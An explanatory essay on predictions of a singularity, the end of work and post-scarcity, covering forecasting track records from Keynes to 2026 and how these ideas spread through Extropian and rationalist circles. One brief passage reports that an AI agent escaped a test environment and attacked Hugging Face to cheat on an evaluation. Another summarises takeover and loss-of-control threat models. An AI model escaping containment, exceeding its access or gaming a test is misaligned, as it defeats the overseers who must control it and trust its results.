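# Predictions of a singularity, the end of work and post-scarcity, and whether they should guide decisions now

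## What is predicted, and how the predictions depend on one another

Many people who build AI, invest in it or write about it expect that in the coming decades machines will exceed human intelligence, technology will change faster than anyone can follow, most paid work will end, and goods will become so plentiful that money matters little. These are separate predictions that rest on different kinds of evidence, though believers often treat them as one forecast. Whether machines can out-think people is an engineering question, while whether everyone gets rich depends heavily on who owns the machines and how governments tax them.

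Nearly all of these predictions appeared together at least as early as 1959, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* by I. J. Good (1959), a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. He expected that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that people would no longer need to work. He thought the result would be either a utopia or the extermination of the human race.

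### Four claims that can come apart

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means an AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at the level of skilled humans, though studies define that threshold differently. *Superintelligence* means an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The *singularity* is a predicted point at which machines drive technological change so fast that earlier expectations about the future no longer apply.

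*Post-work* is a condition in which most people no longer need, or can no longer find, paid employment. People who no longer need a job are comfortable, but those who can't find one may be destitute. The idea has been familiar since the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote about it in 1930. *Post-scarcity* is a condition in which most goods and services cost so little that nearly everyone can have them.

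Any of these could arrive without the others. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expects superintelligence but not the end of work. Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to...*, quotes him saying in July that people will be "much busier than we thought we were supposed to be". Superintelligence might not bring a singularity either. A machine could out-think every physicist and still have to wait years for a particle accelerator, and one doing medical research would have to wait for clinical trials.

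Abundance could also come without any superhuman machine. In *Technological Singularity*, the essay that popularised the singularity, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) took seriously the possibility that computer hardware would level off before any machine "woke up". He thought people would probably see the result as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

In the bleak case, work ends but scarcity doesn't. Machines undercut wages, their owners keep the returns, and displaced workers can't afford what the machines make. Enough specialised machines, each cheaper than a worker, could bring this about without superintelligence. The reverse is also possible, with goods nearly free and most people still employed because they like their jobs or want the few things that remain expensive.

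### Three meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" predates Vinge's essay. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing, spoke of progress approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Later writers attached the term to at least three separate arguments. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people mixed them together, and he sorted them into accelerating change, the event horizon (a limit to foresight) and the intelligence explosion (Yudkowsky, 2007).

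**Accelerating change** is the version of the singularity that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made famous. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) argued that technological progress is exponential and that most people miss this because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would contain about twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. The arithmetic is roughly right (a smooth doubling gives nearer fifteen thousand), but the premise is harder to check because "progress" may not have a single measurable rate, let alone one that doubles every decade. In his version, people merge with their machines. He expected AI to pass for human in conversation by 2029 and the singularity to come in 2045, and in 2024 he told the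 radio programme Science Friday that he was keeping the 2045 date.

In the same chapter, Kurzweil made a post-scarcity forecast that nanotechnology-based devices in the 2020s would make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials and information. That prediction needs its own evidence, which a steady trend in the price of computing doesn't supply.

Vinge used "singularity" to mean **a limit to foresight**. He expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, from computers, networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvements to the brain. Once such minds drive progress, he argued, the models people use to think about the future stop working. Yudkowsky stated the strong form of this claim with a chess example: to know where the computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue.

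The example is weaker than it seems, because a spectator who couldn't guess any of Deep Blue's moves could still sensibly bet on it to win. Anyone who accepts the strong form, that the world after superintelligence is unknowable, also can't promise that it will be rich. Vinge didn't apply the idea that strictly. He forecast "true technological unemployment" on the way to the singularity and possible human extinction after it.

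**The intelligence explosion** is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, each round making the next one faster. The standard source is Good (1965). *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and humans would fall far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

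The argument doesn't establish how large each step would be or how quickly it would happen. Yudkowsky says the process runs away if each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and fizzles out if it sets off fewer. Researchers have recently also examined how much of the industry AI would have to take over. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes one loop that needs only better software, a second that also needs better chip technology, and a third that needs AI to improve chip production as well. The third would be slowest because it involves building factories.

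Yudkowsky's main point was that the modest versions of the three arguments support one another, but the strong versions conflict. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099 assumes that superhuman minds will neither speed up the trend nor make the future unpredictable.

In 2026 several industry leaders announced that the singularity had arrived, mostly in a looser sense than any of these. Kahn (2026) collected the statements in *Welcome to the singularity*. Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on January 1st. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, said humanity was in its "foothills". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave the clearest definition in an October speech to the International Monetary Fund. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026)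 described a drastic rise in the pace of science and technology, too fast for humans to keep up with easily, and said there was now convincing evidence that it had begun.

In July, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*), but by December he said humanity was only "on the eve" of it (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). The singularity has no agreed threshold, so neither statement can be shown to be wrong. Both are better read as reports of how fast things seem to be moving to people inside the industry. They are weak evidence for an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, and in the December interview Altman described full recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself without human input) as a button that people have yet to push.

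### From capable machines to plenty

In the usual prediction of post-scarcity, AI matches human ability, machines replace most labour, output rises greatly, the gains reach most people, and scarcity largely ends. This sequence does not strictly require superintelligence or a singularity, although either could speed it up or make it end badly.

Each step can fail for its own reasons. A machine that matches a person may cost more to run than the person, or patients may insist on a human nurse. Replacing workers may add little to output if a *bottleneck* remains, meaning a task nobody can speed up or a resource nobody can increase, which limits total output however cheap everything else becomes. The owners of the machines may keep the gains. Even in a rich, equal society, some goods, such as beachfront land, would remain scarce.

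Suppose a person gives the first step a probability of 0.8 and each of the next three a probability of 0.5 if the steps before it have happened.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches human ability | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Machines replace most labour | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Output rises greatly | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| The gains reach most people | 0.5 | 0.10 |

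Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10. This generously assumes that scarcity is certain to end once the four steps are complete. Someone who is fairly confident about AI and thinks each later step is as likely as not would therefore give the whole sequence only a one in ten chance.

The middle rows may matter more than the bottom one. For a translator worried about losing an income, the relevant figure is the 0.40, since that income may disappear whether or not plenty follows. On the same numbers, the probability that output soars but the gains do not reach most people is 0.10, the same as the probability that output soars and the gains do reach them.

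Multiplying the chances this way can give a badly wrong answer, because it works only if each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. People tend to judge each step by itself, and the steps may share causes. Suppose that, once AI matches human ability, two kinds of world are equally likely. In one, the machines are cheap and adaptable and governments are competent, and each of the three later steps has a 0.9 chance. In the other, each has a 0.1 chance. Judged by itself, each step still has a 0.5 chance. But the chance of all three is about 0.365, and the chance of the whole chain is about 0.29, nearly three times the first answer.

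One prediction coming true can also make another less likely. If machines replace most labour, workers lose the power to strike, and owners may find it easier to keep the gains. Cutting the last figure from 0.5 to 0.25 for that reason lowers the total to 0.05.

Post-scarcity could also come about in other ways. Cheap energy might make most goods nearly free while people go on working, or governments might share existing output more evenly. If such routes had a one-in-ten chance of succeeding whenever the main chain failed, the overall probability of post-scarcity would be 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19. A long chain of conditions is therefore a stronger reason to doubt one particular path to post-scarcity than to doubt post-scarcity itself.

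### Who expects what

Elon Musk makes the boldest case for **abundance**. *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a July 2026 interview with *The Economist* in which Musk said that money would be irrelevant by 2036. He reasoned that people want money only for goods and services, and that AI and robots will produce more of both than anyone could consume. *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that two months later, after a White House summit, Musk instead promised a "universal high income" and said that jobs would change, as they always have. This forecast differs from the first because people would still use money.

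Altman was more measured in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, given good governance, while people went on loving their families and swimming in lakes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten years. Amodei has always attached conditions to his hopeful predictions, and at the September summit he spoke of "very real risks".

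The investor Vinod Khosla accepted Musk's prediction about money but added a major condition: "only if the politics permits this great abundance". That condition concerns the fourth step of the chain, where expertise in AI gives nobody special authority. All four men also have money or careers that depend on AI. They see unreleased systems before the public does, which is a good reason to listen to them about the first step but a much weaker one about the rest.

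Others expect **mass displacement with concentrated wealth**. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the *Financial Times* in September 2025 that AI would bring massive unemployment and higher profits, making a few people much richer and most people poorer. Amodei partly belongs to this group. He warned in an Axios interview in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. This warning doesn't contradict his hopeful essay, which is mostly about what AI could discover.

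The case for **catastrophe** starts from the same optimism about what machines will be able to do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes this case as the view that superintelligence may come soon, that nobody is on track to have methods for controlling it by then, and that people could not regain control of something so capable once it pursued goals at odds with theirs. People might lose control in a sudden takeover, or slowly, as they hand over one economic and political function after another. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defended the starkest version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). Altman shared some of their worry in December 2026, when he called for limits on how fast and how far self-improvement may go.

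Amadori and colleagues also describe the view that the first country or company to build superintelligence can overpower all the others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in 2024. People who expect dominance and people who expect extinction largely agree about how quickly AI will advance, but disagree about whether its makers can control it.

Believers in **gradual change** doubt that AI will transform the economy so quickly. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that it would add only about 1 percent to the economy by 2035. His estimate depends on how many tasks AI can profitably take over, so progress since then gives some reason to think it is too low. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that businesses and institutions take decades to reorganise around a powerful invention.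 This argument depends less on what AI can do, so better models alone don't refute it.

Finally, a **left-wing post-work tradition** treats abundance as a political aim. The American anarchist Murray Bookchin argued in *Post-Scarcity Anarchism* (1971) that existing technology could already provide enough for everyone, and that hierarchy and private property kept scarcity going. Aaron Bastani, a British writer, updated the argument in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019). Bastani wrote that solar power, automation and gene editing are pushing the cost of many things towards zero, but that firms have to ration them to make a profit, so the public must take control of the gains. Bookchin agrees with the venture capitalist that politics is important, but if Bookchin was right, abundance was already possible without AI.

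By late 2026, AI writes software better than most professional engineers and does original research. Kahn reports that in October OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model, addressing more than 370 outstanding problems. AI systems can also increasingly run laboratory equipment. They are not fully under control. In July, an agent built on two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, although OpenAI was able to shut it down. Most working-age adults still live on wages.

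Some people are already acting on the more distant predictions, or telling others to. Musk, for example, advised people not to worry about saving for retirement. A wrong forecast does little harm until somebody gives up a pension, a degree or a public programme because of it. Which of these claims should change what a person or government decides now, and how firmly would they need to be held?

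## How earlier predictions turned out

Forecasters have predicted dates for the end of work since at least 1930, and for human-level machines since the 1950s. Many of those dates have passed. Forecasts of mass joblessness have repeatedly failed. Forecasts of AI's abilities were far too optimistic in the 1960s but have mostly been too cautious in the past few years.

### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

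In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher within a century. That takes steady growth of 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. He reasoned that technical efficiency was already improving by more than 1 percent a year and that capital might grow by 2 percent. He expected people to meet their basic needs with so little labour that filling their time would become the harder problem. He suggested a fifteen-hour week to share out the remaining work, because he thought most people would be unhappy with none. He also warned of "technological unemployment", when machines save labour faster than people find new uses for it, but he thought it would be temporary.

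Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, checked both of Keynes's predictions against American data. Output per person was on course to reach about eight times its 1929 level by 2029, the top of Keynes's range, despite a world war and a large rise in population that he had not allowed for. The average working week fell from 47 hours in 1930 to just under 39 in 1970, then stopped falling. In 2012 it was 38.5 hours.

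Keynes predicted a 15-hour working week, which was a bigger fall than the earlier trend implied. The full-time week had shrunk from 69 hours to 47 in the century before he wrote. Another fall of 22 hours would have led to a 25-hour week, and another fall of the same proportion to a 32-hour week. His prediction would probably have been wrong even if nothing had changed in the 1970s.

Friedman thinks working hours stopped falling mainly because the distribution of income changed. The median American family's income, after inflation, grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973 but by only 0.6 percent a year from 1973 to 2007. A family that gets little of the growth has little to spend on leisure. *Labor's Paradise Lost*, a 2012 Project Syndicate commentary, gives the same explanation. Friedman also considers whether people kept working because jobs had become more pleasant or because they now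 made their friends at the office. Both may be true, but Americans had been leaving farms for offices long before the 1970s, so neither explains why the decline in hours stopped so abruptly.

Inequality can't be the whole explanation, because by Friedman's figures the average hourly wage of non-supervisory workers was still 64 percent higher in 2013 than in 1947, after inflation. A worker in 2013 could have earned a 1947 worker's pay for forty hours in about 24 hours. Few did, some because employers offer few good jobs at 24 hours a week, and others because they wanted more than a 1947 standard of living. Keynes partly foresaw this. He distinguished needs that people feel whatever their neighbours have from the desire to be better off than their neighbours, and admitted that this desire might be insatiable. The weekly figure also leaves out leisure that people have taken in other forms, such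 as longer retirements.

### The automation debate of the 1960s, and Rifkin

In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", their word for the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. They argued that cybernation would give the economy almost unlimited productive capacity while requiring less and less labour, so jobs could no longer be most people's source of income. They recommended that the government guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right, and they wanted large programmes of education, housing and public transport to ease the transition.

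American unemployment then fell, from an average of 5.2 percent in 1964 to 3.5 percent in 1969.

Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in 1964. Its members included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and the head of IBM, Thomas Watson Jr. They reported in 1966 that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". They thought unemployment had been high because total spending had grown too slowly to employ a growing workforce, and that the government could correct this through taxes and spending. The fall in unemployment supports their diagnosis, although spending on the Vietnam War caused part of the fall.

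The commissioners still proposed public-service jobs for people who couldn't find other work, two years of free education beyond high school, a computerised job-matching service and a minimum income for families. Both groups therefore recommended a minimum income, even though they disagreed about the future. Congress never enacted one. The federal government began experiments with a negative income tax in 1968, and President Richard Nixon's plan for a minimum family income passed the House of Representatives in 1970 but failed in the Senate.

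Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, made the most famous failed forecast of the period. He wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". In 1985 no machine could hold an ordinary conversation or drive across a city. Simon also expected automation to be compatible with full employment, because people would move into the work where machines had the smallest advantage over them. He was right about employment, but that forecast was easier to get right because machines advanced much less than he expected.

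In *The End of Work* (1995), the American writer Jeremy Rifkin predicted that information technology would eliminate tens of millions of jobs in farming, manufacturing and services. He expected unemployment to rise around the world while a small elite of managers and "knowledge workers" took the gains. He wanted governments to pay people to work in community organisations, funded partly by cutting military budgets. Over the next five years, American unemployment fell from 5.6 to 4.0 percent. Rifkin was right that manufacturing jobs would decline. American factories employed about 17 million people in 1995 and fewer than 12 million in 2010, though imports from China caused part of the fall. But service industries added more jobs than factories lost.

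Readers already had a reason to doubt Rifkin in 1995. If machines were replacing workers on a large scale, output per worker should have been rising quickly, but it had risen slowly since the early 1970s.

### Dated predictions about AI

Examples can be chosen to make forecasters look foolish, so systematic collections of predictions are more useful. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for machines with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, and the pair used the data to test two popular jokes about AI forecasters. The data didn't support the joke that forecasters always expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The joke that AI is always about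 twenty years away had more support, as 34 of the 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 had clustered around similar distances.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported, because of a spreadsheet error, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, worked out that they had probably mistaken a column recording how each person reached a prediction for a record of who was an expert, and both men agreed. The error put Kurzweil, Good and several others in both groups.

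Armstrong then compared four groups, with few predictions in each:

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

People who had chosen to work on AGI expected it soonest, which could reflect either knowledge or enthusiasm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still repeats the mistaken claim that expert and non-expert predictions are indistinguishable.

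Without that finding, the case against AI forecasters is weaker but still substantial. They disagree by decades, so many of them must be wrong. AI Impacts, the research project that published Grace's correction, notes that the predictions as a whole can still be informative. For example, when a hundred people guess the weight of an ox, the average can be accurate even if every guess is wrong.

The saying that human-level AI is "always twenty years away" describes people who publish predictions much better than it describes the field. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduced two older polls in which ordinary researchers were far more cautious. In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. Only 18 percent chose twenty years or less, while 44 percent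 chose fifty years or more. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 41 percent of respondents thought it would take machines more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent said machines never would.

Müller and Bostrom's survey is a good record of what researchers believed in 2012 and 2013, when neural networks were just becoming prominent. They asked when AI would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answers were a 10 percent chance by 2022, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075. Only 170 of the 549 people invited replied, and enthusiasts replied more often, with response rates of 65 percent among people invited from two AGI conferences and 29 percent among the hundred most-cited AI researchers. This bias had a limited effect, since the most-cited group's median date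 for a 50 percent chance was 2050, ten years after the overall median.

It is too early to judge the 2040 forecast, but respondents could evidently give a plausible date without knowing how AI would get there. Asked which approaches might contribute most, and allowed to choose several, 48 percent picked cognitive science and 40 percent picked artificial neural networks, which underlie all of today's leading systems.

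Some well-known researchers made very different predictions. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (2016) quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI and 2028 as the mean of his forecast. It also quotes Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, who thought evil robots might take hundreds of years to become possible. Legg's forecast, which looked extreme at the time, now seems much more reasonable.

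*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported that in surveys after 2016, the expected date of AGI had moved later, mostly to between 2040 and 2070. The review was published in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. Expert estimates have since moved much earlier, but Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field still has too few forecasts with known outcomes to tell whether anyone's AGI dates are reliable.

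### Marking Kurzweil

Kurzweil's predictions are easier to check than most forecasters' because so many of them were short-range. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes 2009 in detail. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 86 percent of them correct or essentially correct. Armstrong later recruited volunteers to rate the predictions for 2009, and they rated only about 42 percent true or weakly true. A second group of volunteers rated the book's predictions for 2019 and found about a quarter true or weakly true and more than half plainly false.

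Much of the gap between Kurzweil's score of 86 percent and the volunteers' 42 percent comes from how the predictions were worded. Kurzweil could count a prediction as correct if the technology existed, while a volunteer might want to see people using it. He was better at predicting devices, such as small portable computers with wireless connections, than habits. For example, he expected people to dictate most of their text by 2009.

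Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh used the book as one of five case studies and found across the five that experts tend to be overconfident and that models beat expert judgement. Still, 42 percent may be respectable for specific claims made ten years ahead. It's hard to know, because few other people published a comparable list for the same year. Kurzweil's best-known prediction, that a computer would pass for human in conversation by 2029, seemed outlandish to many in 1999, but that date now looks late, if anything.

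### Forecasts that were too cautious

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in AI, climate or other relevant fields, and others were "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. The organisers scored the first 38 questions to resolve in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On four measures of AI progress, the participants had given these probabilities to what then happened:

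| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A forecaster who gives events a 2.3 percent chance expects about one in 43 of them to happen, so a single one proves little. The four results in the table are also closer to one large miss than to four separate ones, because a single unexpected jump in language models would raise them all. Still, the forecasters were careful people with good records, and the superforecasters did worse than the experts.

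The participants were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and the median domain expert expected machines to remove sixty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. Across all the resolved questions, individual participants were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change. That rule is accurate for most things, which probably explains why superforecasters lean towards it and why they underestimated progress in AI.

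By the end of 2024, people who followed AI closely had adjusted their predictions. Epoch AI, a research group, helped score a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the group was unusually bullish.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
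| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were mostly good, although some were easier than they look. OpenAI's o3 model had just raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent, so at least some respondents started from the higher figure. The forecasts of effects outside the laboratory were worse, with some too low and others too high. Even these enthusiasts expected only about half the revenue that AI companies reached, but about three times as much public concern as there was.

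A forecaster's record on short-run questions, such as next year's AI test scores, is a poor guide to whether to trust their view of 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risks. Similarly, in the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines before 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later.

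The largest surprise so far has been in mathematics. Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date. They argued that forecasters can often predict how long hard work will take, but not when someone will have a new idea. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's internal models, sixteen months after the Olympiad result to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance.

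djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, wrote in early December that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems in a few months, and that this had no precedent in the history of science. As recently as August, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) had counted only three AI-assisted solutions in 2026 from a handful of famous problem lists. That count covered only those lists, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

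*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, after trying its model on about 4,000 problems. Only 21 percent were counterexamples, so most were not lucky finds of a single counterexample. Each result took on average about three hours of ordinary computing time on a commercial service.

Almost none of this has reached daily life yet. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results. He also thought that dwelling on this was a misunderstanding of mathematics, since its ideas tend to find uses later. Both points seem right, and they fit a common pattern in which a capability can arrive years before forecasters expect it and still take a long time to affect people outside the field.

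### What "people always say this" leaves out

People have been predicting the end of work for generations, and sceptics often cite this history against new predictions. It is a fair reason to distrust the forecasters, but it is weaker evidence about whether mass automation will happen, because forecasts that put it too early would fail even if it eventually happened.

A simple calculation shows how much weight the failures can bear. Suppose someone in 1960 thought there was a 50 percent chance that machines would take over most work within the next hundred years, with every year equally likely. If the takeover was coming, there was still a 34 percent chance that it wouldn't have arrived by 2026. Seeing that it hasn't should lower the original 50 percent to

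(0.5 × 0.34) ÷ (0.5 × 0.34 + 0.5) ≈ 0.25.

Sixty-six years without the predicted event should halve this person's confidence, which is a large drop but still leaves it well above zero. The chance for each remaining year rises from 0.5 percent to about 0.75 percent, because the remaining confidence is spread over fewer years. These figures don't take account of what AI can now do.

The answer also depends on which past cases someone treats as comparable. Compared with *The Triple Revolution* and *The End of Work*, a forecast of mass unemployment looks like one more false alarm. Compared with forecasts of AI test scores since 2022, a forecast of rapid change looks cautious if anything. Friedman notes that farmers and farm labourers made up about 45 percent of American workers in 1870 and make up barely 1 percent today, and their descendants found other work. Horses had no other work to move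 into, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from roughly 25 million around 1920 to about 3 million by 1960. Whether workers facing AI are more like farmhands or more like horses depends on whether there will still be enough tasks that people do better or more cheaply than machines, which can't be determined by counting old forecasts.

The record of earlier forecasts supports being more sceptical of predictions about social change than of predictions about technology. Musk's prediction that money will be irrelevant by 2036 should be discounted much more heavily than a prediction about which problems AI will solve by then, because it also requires employers, governments and consumers to change their behaviour by that date. Keynes's forecast is especially relevant because output grew as he predicted and the fifteen-hour week still didn't follow. The failures of the 1964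 and 1995 forecasts are less informative. Both forecasts were based on the belief that machines were about to replace most human labour, which the machines of the time couldn't do, so their failure is weak evidence about what would happen to wages and jobs if machines could.

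## How the ideas spread in technology communities

*The Triple Revolution* was sent to the White House and *The End of Work* was sold in bookshops, but the predictions now common in the AI industry spread mainly through a small network of people, many of them in California, who read one another's writing for decades. Some of them later founded or funded the companies that are building AI. Their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, because people who learned an idea from the same source didn't reach it independently.

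### From a mailing list to an institute

In 1988 Max More, a British philosophy student who had moved to Los Angeles, and his friend T. O. Morrow produced fifty copies of a magazine called *Extropy*. They meant the title as the opposite of entropy. The Extropians wanted technology to defeat ageing, raise human intelligence and eventually replace the human body, and most of them also wanted little or no government. Their email list began in 1991 and their first conference was in 1994, according to *The Extropian Creed* (2000) by Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew several members and later helped to popularise the term AGI.

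The movement was tiny. In *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the *Observer*, McClellan (1995) counted about 360 paying members and another 500 readers of the mailing list. One member, who worked at Apple, was already looking forward to "the godlike powers and a post-scarcity economy".

The list mattered because of its members. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among them. Maxwell Tabarrok, who read through the archive for *A double feature on the Extropians*, was "constantly surprised" by how much of the modern debate about AI he found there. In *Extropia's Children Redux*, Evans (2023) traces cryptocurrencies to the same list.

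Ideas passed in both directions between science fiction and the list. More owned a large collection of science fiction, and McClellan met a member who made props for science-fiction films. In a comment at Roots of Progress, More recalled that the novelist Charles Stross had credited the list with many of the ideas in *Accelerando*, a 2005 novel about a singularity. Journalists also helped spread the ideas. In *BOOK/SOC*, More (1997) told the list that he had found "quite a few fans" at a party at *Wired* magazine.

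Yudkowsky was 17 when he began to promote the singularity in technology communities. In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced a web page that offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the singularity as fast as possible. Three years later he had a plan for reaching it, and in *SITE*, Yudkowsky (2000) gave 2010 as the target date, assuming that work started soon. He wrote in *The Plan to Singularity* that he didn't intend the future he described as speculation: "I intend to spend my life making it real."

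Later in 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who provided the money. By MIRI's account, its first goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and by 2003 Yudkowsky had realised that getting such a machine to share human values would be a problem. He still aimed to build one, and until 2006 the institute's tax forms gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

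### Conferences, courses and careers

From 2006 the institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, at first with Stanford University. doc.surf's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists the investor Peter Thiel as a funder. The Summit brought researchers and investors together. Hassabis spoke there in 2010, the year he co-founded DeepMind, and met Thiel, who became one of the company's first investors.

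Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in 2008, on a NASA research campus in Silicon Valley. It sold short courses to executives and entrepreneurs and awarded no degrees. It taught that many technologies were improving exponentially and would soon solve humanity's largest problems. Diamandis and the journalist Steven Kotler made the same case in *Abundance* (2012). Business audiences therefore mostly heard the optimistic version, in which accelerating change leads to abundance.

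The worried version spread separately, through blog posts and a web forum. In 2012 the institute sold its name and the Summit to Singularity University. Yudkowsky later wrote that "singularity" had picked up "unsavory connotations" and told readers to forget the word. He had already spent years writing blog posts on how to reason well, and in 2009 he used them to start LessWrong, a web forum whose members call themselves rationalists. MIRI lists the posts among his "field-building efforts". Many people who came to the forum to read about probability and cognitive bias became worried about AI.

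Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, began at about the same time in Oxford, where Bostrom was already based. In 2005 the technology writer James Martin gave the university more than £70 million, and according to *The misfit prodigy* a small part of it paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Some effective altruists concluded that the most was at stake in the distant future, a view called longtermism, and that AI was the most likely thing to ruin that future.

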